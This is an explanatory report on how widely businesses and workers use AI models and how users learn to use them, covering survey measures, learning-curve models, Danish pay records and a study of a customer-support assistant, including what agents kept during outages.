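# How widely AI models are used for coding and office work, and how people and organisations learn to use them well

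## Adoption, learning curves and what a pause would hold fixed

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, code and images, and then produce text, code or images when a person gives them instructions. Programmers use them to write and repair software, and office workers use them to draft, summarise, search and analyse. Several kinds of tool run on these models. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude reply in conversation, autocomplete tools suggest the next lines of code as a programmer types, and coding agents read files, edit code and run commands over many steps until they finish a task. The most capable general models available at a given date are called frontier models.

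Companies have adopted AI tools while the models kept improving. A firm that gets more out of AI this year than last may be benefiting from a better model, from staff who have learned what to ask for and what to check, or from both. How much each contributes matters to a manager choosing between paying for staff training and waiting for the next release. It also matters for AI policy, because some people who worry about more powerful systems propose a pause, in which developers would stop training more capable frontier models while existing ones stayed in use. If most of the gains so far came from learning, a good part of the growth could continue during a pause, but if they came from new models, growth would slow sharply.

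### Adoption, intensity and effectiveness

Discussions of "AI use" often conflate adoption, intensity and effectiveness. Adoption is whether a person or firm uses AI at all in a stated period, and the adoption rate is the share that does. Intensity is how much they use it, measured in hours, messages or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that vendors charge for). Effectiveness is the time saved, extra work finished or improvement in quality, compared with the same people working without AI.

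In a firm of 1,000 people where 900 ask a chatbot to polish one email a week, the adoption rate is 90% but the intensity of use is close to zero. If 30 of the firm's programmers then start running coding agents all day, intensity rises sharply and adoption hardly changes. Neither figure shows whether those programmers are producing useful software. In surveys of firms, a bank counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI. An employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its workers, corrects for the bank's size but not for how few of its staff use AI.

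Firms commonly adopt AI but use it only lightly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

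Token use can also rise much faster than output. In the spring of 2026 some technology executives treated heavy token use as a point of pride, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it. By July, companies were watching costs climb without a similar rise in productivity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026). That account relies on executives and consultants, but records from one company show a similar pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) within a year. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer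 per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending may still be worthwhile, since $856 is small beside a programmer's salary, but token use would have been a poor measure of results.

Vendors' own records are most useful for measuring how intensively customers use AI. *How Organizations Use AI*, by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all employed or paid by OpenAI, counts messages, output tokens and weekly active users in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. They grew nearly fourfold among firms that were already customers at the start, so a count of customers would have missed about half of the growth.

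One American survey measures adoption, hours of use and time saved separately. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, hours worked with AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of all work hours, and hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. Hours saved divided by hours worked with AI, a crude measure of effectiveness, fell from about 0.39 to 0.35, even though models improved greatly. But respondents estimate their own savings, and newcomers who are still learning may pull the average down, so experienced users may well have become more effective.

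### Three things that change together

The model is the most visible source of improvement, but users also learn which tasks to hand over, how to word a request (a prompt) and where errors are easy to miss. Organisations contribute through training, rules and review, and through the harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions, memory and checks. Programming teams often keep instructions for their agents in short text files beside the code, and *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links such files to a smaller loss of code quality after a team adopts coding agents.

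Improvement with an AI tool can come from changes to the tool as well as from users learning it, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers in industry worked with an agent on two separate days. On the second day, their solutions were closer in quality and readability to ones written without AI, though the gap in functionality mostly remained. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to having reconfigured the agent between the two days, so the gains may not all reflect developers learning to use it.

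*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) models the quality of a user's output as 1 − k/(θs), where θ is the AI model's capacity, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. If k is 0.05 and θ and s are both 0.5, quality is 0.8. Doubling either the model's capacity or the user's skill raises it to 0.9. Capacity and skill enter the formula only as a product, so it is impossible to tell from output alone which of them went up.

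### Two shapes of learning curve

A learning curve is the relation between accumulated experience with a tool and the results obtained with it. The idea entered economics from aircraft manufacturing, where the engineer T. Wright noticed in 1936 that labour per aircraft fell by a constant fraction each time total output doubled. In the power form that follows from this, the cost of the nth unit is

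c(n) = c1 × n^(−b),

where c1 is the cost of the first unit and b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling cuts time by 20%, cost estimators speak of an 80% slope, and by the definition in GAO's *Unit Formulation*, a page from the United States Government Accountability Office, b comes out at 0.32 (ln 0.8 divided by ln 2, with the sign reversed). A task that takes 10 hours the first time takes 8 hours on the second try, 6.4 on the fourth and 5.12 on the eighth. The cuts never stop, but each one needs twice as much experience as the last.

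The saturating form has a ceiling. The share of attainable skill that a person has reached after time t is

1 − e^(−rt),

where r is the learning rate. With r = 0.3 a month, a user has 59% of the attainable skill after three months, 83% after six and 97% after twelve. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, use this form for workers learning to use AI and give each person a separate rate.

To compare the two, suppose that a worker does the same 10-hour task once a month, and that under the saturating form practice can never cut the time below 5 hours.

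| Time since first try | Power form (20% per doubling) | Saturating form (r = 0.3, floor of 5 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 hours | 10.0 hours |
| 3 months | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 7 months | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 12 months | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 24 months | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 60 months | 2.7 | 5.0 |

After seven months the two curves differ by half an hour, which ordinary variation between tasks would easily hide. After five years one worker takes about half as long as the other. Most people have used coding agents for far less than five years, so early data fit both curves about equally well, even though the curves give very different forecasts for a long pause.

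The shape of a learning curve may depend more on the work than on the worker. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation a learner meets is one they have already mastered and not forgotten. If a job consists of 20 equally common situations and one encounter is enough to master each, the level is 64% after 20 encounters and 95% after 60, which is very nearly the saturating curve. If a few situations are common and many others are rare, the same mechanism produces a power curve, because there are always rare situations the learner has yet to meet. Much office work and programming probably resembles the second case. An important limitation of the model is that each situation is either mastered or not, and mastering one doesn't help with the others, whereas a programmer who learns to check an agent's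 tests on one project presumably checks them on the next.

Averages can mislead here too. Psychologists long favoured the power form for the speed-up that comes with practice. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), later work traced it to averaging over people who each follow an exponential, which is the saturating form. If one colleague learns at a rate of 1 a month and another at 0.1, their average skill after three months is 60%, almost the same as a single rate of 0.3 gives. After a year their average is 85%, while the single rate gives 97%, because the slow learner is still improving. A company's average can therefore keep rising long after many of its staff have levelled off. A flat stretch also doesn't always mean that learning has ended. Novikov describes an 1899 study of telegraph operators whose speed stalled while they were moving from reading letters to reading whole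 words, and then rose again.

### Four comparisons that could separate learning from better models

Novikov points out that learning can be measured only when the conditions and the goal stay constant. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the learner changed or the conditions did. AI users have rarely had constant conditions, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

He and colleagues followed a panel of 802 developers for 28 months. They estimate that a developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept growing, reaching 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. Following the same people over time removes stable differences between them, but much else at the company changed during the study. Three frontier models came out, staff switched from one coding tool to another, and automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to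 about 84%. To isolate the effect of the models, the researchers added a marker for each release date and, as a check, a fake release in August 2025, when no model came out. The fake release showed as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not attribute a particular gain to any model, and the growth they associate with accumulated use may include some of the models' improvement. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, cut the average effect from about 42% to between 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level.

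Comparing newer and longer-term users on the same date controls for changes in the models, since everyone has access to the same ones. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and about 4 points more likely after adjusting for task, model and country. But this gap could be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who is in each group rather than from their experience with Claude. Early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got nothing from Claude have dropped out of the data.

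Holding the model fixed over time makes it possible to separate users' learning from improvements in the model. Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of OpenAI's image generators, the older DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, and gave them at least ten tries at reproducing a picture. One DALL-E 3 group used software that rewrote their prompts without telling them. The researchers later ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the newer model's advantage. Nearly all the rest came from the longer, more detailed prompts that people wrote once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do. This is the cleanest available separation of the model's effect from the user's, but it covers only image generation, in a session of at most 25 minutes in December 2023. Each person also worked on a single picture, so the experiment can't separate practice with the tool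 from familiarity with the picture. At work, people seldom use a fixed model for long because vendors keep replacing their models, and those who stay on an old one are an unusual group.

Finally, researchers can take the tool away and test what people retain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying unfamiliar material learned more than students who could not, and a smaller gain remained once the tool was gone. This kind of test measures knowledge of the subject but not skill with the tool, because someone who has become excellent at directing a coding agent can't show that skill without one.

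### What a pause would freeze

A pause would freeze the weights of the best available models, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. People could still learn to use the models better, firms could rewrite their procedures, and vendors could improve the harness. If the learning curve follows the saturating form with r = 0.3, someone who first used a coding agent on the day a pause began would reach 97% of the attainable skill a year later. As more workers started, national gains could keep growing for years after the most practised users had reached their ceiling.

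That ceiling depends partly on the model. In the equations of Cho and colleagues, a worker's learning term multiplies the productivity of the AI on the task, and a separate term between 0 and 1 for the organisation multiplies the result. Both terms can rise during a pause, but neither can exceed 1. Once both reach it, only more data or more specialists would add anything. The image experiment also showed that gains depend on the model. When Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 through DALL-E 2, the better prompts brought no detectable benefit. Some of what looks like learning is a response to a stronger model, and it would end once users had adapted to the last one released.

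A pause would also preserve skills that new releases now erode. Prompts that suit one version of a model can work worse or fail on the next, so part of each year's learning is relearning. With the model fixed, a team's prompts and instruction files would keep working, and the time now spent adapting them to new releases could go into improving them. Not every software change would be an improvement, however. In the image experiment, automatic prompt rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage because it added details that users had not asked for.

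The boundary of a pause is least clear for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as a firm's own documents. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model is no longer strictly frozen, but it does not necessarily produce a more capable frontier model. Whether a pause allowed it would depend on how the drafters defined training.

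## How many businesses and workers use AI: the United States surveys

During a pause, existing models could still spread to people and firms that do not yet use them, so it matters how many already do. American surveys from late 2025 produced very different estimates. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares all three and attributes most of the gap to differences in whom each survey counts.

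### The Census Bureau's question and its three wordings

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year it draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each firm once every 12 weeks for a year. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), answering is voluntary and the sample leaves out farms, government offices, religious organisations and businesses without employees. The survey therefore misses freelance programmers who work alone.

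Only about one firm in ten replies to the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms answered between November 2025 and February 2026, when the Bureau added a longer set of questions called the AI supplement. The Bureau adjusts its weights so that states, sectors and size groups where many firms don't reply still count fully. If firms interested in AI are more likely to reply, the weights can't correct for that, but this bias is probably small because most of the regular questions are about other topics, such as demand, hiring and prices.

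Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses, about the previous two weeks, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" On 17 November 2025 it replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". The programmer Simon Willison records this change and, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), treats the answers before and after it as separate series. A furniture maker whose sales staff drafted emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

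The new wording roughly doubled the reported rate. Allen's figures imply that just under 10% of firms used AI in September 2025, after a rise of 3.9 percentage points in a year, and the new series began at 17.3%. A government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks in between, but at the earlier pace the rate would have risen by less than half a point in that time, so nearly all of the jump comes from the wording. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, such as law and consulting. Manufacturers had probably been using AI more in their offices than on the production line.

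The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in the new series, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, while 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Growth then picked up, and the share reached 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy that republishes the Census figures. Firms had forecast about 22% for that autumn, slightly underestimating their own adoption.

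The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and gives the former name in a note. The new term covers the same technologies, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). In the first survey with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The share answering yes changed little, from 24.6% to 24.2%, and was 25.0% in the newest release, which covers the two weeks ending 1 November.

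### Which firms use AI, and for what

Use is nearly flat among firms with fewer than 50 employees and climbs steeply above that. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026, all of which used the November 2025 wording:

| Number of employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
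| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Larger firms are more likely to use AI partly because they have more employees, any one of whom might use it. The order in which firms adopted AI is more informative. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI in spring 2026, so the smallest firms seem to have caught up over the summer.

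Differences between industries are at least as large. In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, around 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate reached 50% to 60%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

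In the supplement, 57% of firms that had adopted AI reported using it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, purchasing and distribution. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported that workers used it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

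Two thirds of adopters said that AI helped people with tasks without replacing any or creating new ones. Among firms that did hand tasks to AI, 71% handed over only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly tended to do better commercially, but the survey can't show which came first, since firms that are doing well can more easily afford new software and the staff time to set it up.

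### From 18% of firms to 32% of jobs

In the supplement, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The employment-weighted rate for the same firms and months was 32%.

In an invented town with 100 firms, 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 have 90 workers each, so the small firms and the large firms each employ 900 people in total. Thirteen of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, which is 18% of all firms. Those 13 small firms employ 130 people and the five large ones employ 450, so firms that use AI employ 580 of the town's 1,800 workers, or 32%.

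Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of jobs, while about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. The firm rate therefore mostly reflects AI use at very small businesses, while the employment-weighted rate mostly reflects use at large ones. The 32% is the share of people who work at AI-using firms, whether or not they use AI themselves.

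### Asking workers and executives

The Real-Time Population Survey, run by three economists, asks 5,000 to 6,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers did, 35.2% had used it at work in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share using it for their job had reached 45% by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024.

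In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered questions about AI in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. Their firms counted as adopters if they used any of seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms were adopters, and 54% generated text with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

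| Survey, late 2025 | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, each firm counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, weighted by jobs | The same | 32% of jobs |
| Real-Time Population Survey | The worker uses generative AI for the job | 41% of workers |
| Atlanta Fed executives, weighted by jobs | Text generation with language models | 54% of jobs |
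| Atlanta Fed executives, weighted by jobs | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78% of jobs |

All of these could be true in the invented town. Suppose 60% of the 580 people at the 18 AI-using firms use generative AI themselves (348 people), and 32% of the other 1,220 workers use a chatbot on their own initiative (about 390). Together they are 41% of the town's workers. Suppose the executives are then asked a wider question that also covers robots and machine learning, and all ten large firms and 50 of the small ones say yes. Those firms employ 1,400 people, or 78% of the town's workers.

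The example only works if many people use AI at firms that report none. The Census figures suggest that such hidden use still explains a good deal, though Allen doubts this because executives now report such high adoption. In the supplement, firms where employees used AI for work tasks had 41% of all jobs. If nobody used AI anywhere else, every employee of those firms would have to use it for the worker survey's figure, also 41%, to be right. The Census leaves out government offices and the self-employed, so the two surveys cover somewhat different people, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The person who fills in the Census form probably misses a good deal of what colleagues do.

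The worker survey is the best guide to how many people have begun learning to use these tools through practice. The Census rate is a closer guide to how many firms have changed how they operate, though it still includes firms that have changed very little.

Equitable Growth's article on the worker survey pools responses from nearly 14,000 workers, who each saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation and marked the ones that AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but more than half of the people doing a task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8% used AI, although measures of what the technology can do predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors hold back AI use in this kind of work, and a more capable model would not remove the privacy rules.

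Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. The article attributes this partly to learning, but selection may also contribute, because people who are keen on the technology tend to start earlier. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference between workers, which rules out some forms of selection, but the survey did not measure enthusiasm.

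### Figures from other countries

Official statistics elsewhere show the same divide between large and small firms. In the Czech Republic, nearly three quarters of large firms used AI in 2026, according to Czech Statistical Office figures reported in Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* ("The number of Czech firms using AI has doubled"). Across all the firms surveyed, 31% used AI to produce text, program code or speech, and about a fifth used it to make images, video or music. Only 17% paid for cloud tools built on generative AI, so many of the other users probably used free versions. These figures are hard to compare with the Census Bureau's because the Czech office asks about several separate uses, while the Bureau asks a single question.

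### Denmark: from reported use to wages and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers to government records to find out whether using AI had changed workers' pay or hours, which a survey alone can't show. They worked with Statistics Denmark, which can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox and holds monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers to take the survey, in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people answered each time, and the 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces.

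Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, and other chatbot users earned about 4% more. But the records showed that both gaps existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who were already better paid were more likely to start using chatbots.

To remove this selection effect, Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time between users and non-users, rather than levels (a difference-in-differences method). If users' earnings rose by 8% after November 2022 and those of comparable non-users also rose by 8%, the estimated effect is zero, however large the initial gap. Their estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages centre on zero, and by December 2024 they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a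 day.

The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), used records to June 2024. Users reported saving an average of only 2.8% of their work hours, and the researchers estimated that 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. At 5%, a person who saved 2.8% of their hours would earn about 0.14% more, or roughly $70 a year on a salary of $50,000. No survey of this size could detect so small a difference, but the study would have detected the gain if all of it had reached pay.

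In the 2024 survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 8% of users whose employers had done nothing about chatbots reported entirely new tasks created by AI, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers were active. Checking AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance accounted for 35% of these new tasks. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly from dealing with students' use of AI.

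Employers' decisions went along with large differences in use:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The first row supports the idea that many people use AI at firms that report not using it, although the Danish survey covered only occupations that suit chatbots. The other rows suggest that organisations can greatly increase use without any change in the models. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation and of similar age and experience, but employers were not chosen at random, and some may have encouraged chatbot use because their staff were already keen.

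The one clear change in the records was that users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since November 2022, especially IT support and clerical work. The two groups had not differed in this way before ChatGPT. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Much of that difference could be the usual raise from changing occupation, since people seldom move for lower pay.

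The study has two limits. Pay is an indirect measure of productivity, and the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022. If firms produced more without paying more, the study would have missed it. The study also covers early tools, since its records end in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, and its survey asked about chatbots. Its finding of no effect on pay from chatbots in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about coding agents that work for hours on their own.

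Later American data show a larger change for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

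Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The decline may therefore have some other cause that affects the same occupations. Firms may also have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would miss this. The American records run 18 months longer and cover stronger models, but they sort people by how well AI could do their work, so they cannot show whether a given employer used it.

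Employers expect more change than they have seen. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, economists mostly at Federal Reserve Banks, found little evidence of near-term job losses across the economy in 2026. But larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, and smaller ones expected modest growth. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, who predicted that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

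## A customer-support assistant and what its users kept when it was switched off

Surveys and pay records show how many people use AI, but seldom whether using it makes them better at their jobs. Customer support is easier to study because companies log and time every chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used such records to follow 5,172 support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant sometimes crashed, so the researchers could also see how its users worked without it.

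Most of the agents who got the assistant started using it in the autumn of 2020 or the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model many generations behind current ones, so the size of the gain could be very different with a current model. The records are still valuable because they show who improved, how quickly, and how much of the improvement they kept.

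### The tool and the rollout

The employer, a Fortune 500 company, sells business software to small American firms. Most of its agents worked in the Philippines and answered questions on topics such as payroll and account access, in chats that averaged about 40 minutes. During each chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to internal technical documents. Only the agent saw these suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them.

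Each agent had to attend a three-hour training session before getting the assistant. Only two people ran these sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of agents, so people on the same team started in different months. The share of the average team with the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues who did not.

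Managers decided which agents got the assistant first. The agents who got it had solved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. A simple comparison gives a 24% gain in problems solved an hour. Following each agent over time and allowing for months in the job reduces the estimate to 15%, or about 0.3 more problems an hour. Other statistical methods give estimates from 11% to 29%. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed on average, so quality did not fall as agents got faster.

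### Who gained

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before the agents got access to the assistant. With it, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month on the job solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that AI makes novices about a third more productive.

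The best agents' success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or led them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

A later randomised trial found the same pattern with a much smaller average effect. In early 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an assistant to about half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access shortened chats by 1.1%, about six seconds, and did not change the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. The lowest-rated fifth of agents finished chats 5.9% faster and their ratings rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, while the ratings of the top fifth fell by 0.3 points.

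Alibaba's chats lasted about eight minutes, company rules fixed what agents could offer, and agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the smaller average doesn't mean that AI had become less useful.

### Month by month after adoption

In the older study, the gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady until the records end, five months after adoption. New employees' records show a longer learning process than the few weeks this suggests. They all began at about 1.8 solved problems an hour. Agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. A third group got access in their fifth month, and their output then began to rise as quickly as that of the agents who had always had it. These comparisons are between different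 people, some of whom left during the period, so they are weaker evidence than the estimates that follow each agent.

Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, either by copying them or by typing something very similar. Those who followed the fewest in their first month gained about 10% in output, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. This could be a selection effect, since people for whom the suggestions worked well had more reason to use them. But the most sceptical third, who began by following fewer than 20% of suggestions, raised their rate by more than half within five months, which fits people discovering that the advice was useful. Growing use can also mean that agents find copying easier than thinking, since the best agents also followed more suggestions over time, even as the quality of their chats declined.

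The vendor updated the model during the rollout, but the updates explain little of how agents' performance changed over time. Agents who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

### How the assistant passed on good agents' habits

The vendor had fine-tuned GPT-3 on the company's past chats, labelled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The vendor gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Some of what these agents do is hard to put in a manual. For example, they ask more questions before proposing a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. When a new agent faced a complaint similar to one in the past chats, the assistant could suggest wording close to what a good agent would have used. Managers coached each agent only once a week, and often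 did little more than point out a poor performance figure.

The changes in the agents' writing fit this explanation. The researchers scored how similar two sets of chats were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Similarity between the weakest and strongest agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after adoption, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. For comparison, one agent's chats from different months before adoption scored 0.67 against each other. Shifts in what customers asked about could account for part of these changes.

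The assistant also helped most with problems where agents lacked practice but it had enough examples. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14%, compared with 10% for the most common topics, which even novices can handle, and 11% for the rarest, where it had few examples.

This way of passing on habits depends on good agents continuing to write their own replies. If they increasingly copy suggestions, later versions of the model will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the model's quality, but their study was short.

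### What happened during outages

Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020 an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the usual 30–40% to nearly 100%. The researchers compared chats during the largest outages with the same agents' chats before they had the assistant, adjusting for time in the job. If agents had relied on the assistant without learning from it, their chats would have returned to their earlier length during the outages.

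Chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before adoption, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Agents who had an outage one month after adoption were hardly faster than before, while those who had one after three months were clearly faster. Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start sped up during outages, but those who had mostly ignored them did not, even after long access.

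This is good evidence that many agents learned something about the job itself, as distinct from how to direct an AI tool. But the size of the effect is unreliable. Taken literally, the figures mean that agents worked faster without the assistant than with it. More likely, the chats during outages happened to be easier, or the estimates are noisy because outages were rare. The researchers also had no data on whether each chat solved the problem, so the test measures only speed. An agent who had learned to end chats quickly without fixing anything would look skilled. An outage of a few hours also can't show whether agents would keep the skill after a month without the tool.

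### Skill that fades or never forms

Other studies have taken the tool away and found people doing worse. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review several of them:

| Who used AI | What it did | Results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students | Answered maths questions without restriction | Exam marks 17% lower than those of students who never had it |
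| 52 developers | Helped them work with an unfamiliar programming library | 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those without AI |
| 133 patent lawyers, over three months | Helped them draft | Senior lawyers did better than those without AI; junior lawyers showed no average gain |
| Doctors performing colonoscopies | Flagged possible growths | Share of examinations that found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |

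Only the doctors appear to have lost a skill they already had. That study compared examinations before and after AI arrived, so something else may also have changed, and the tool was an image detector, not generative AI. The students and developers failed to build a new skill. The students' practice marks rose by 48% while the chatbot was available, so a teacher looking only at those marks would have concluded that it was working very well.

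*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a faster effect in trials with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of help with short arithmetic and reading tasks, people who lost the assistant solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so the drop probably reflects effort and expectations more than lost skill, although people who give up sooner also practise less.

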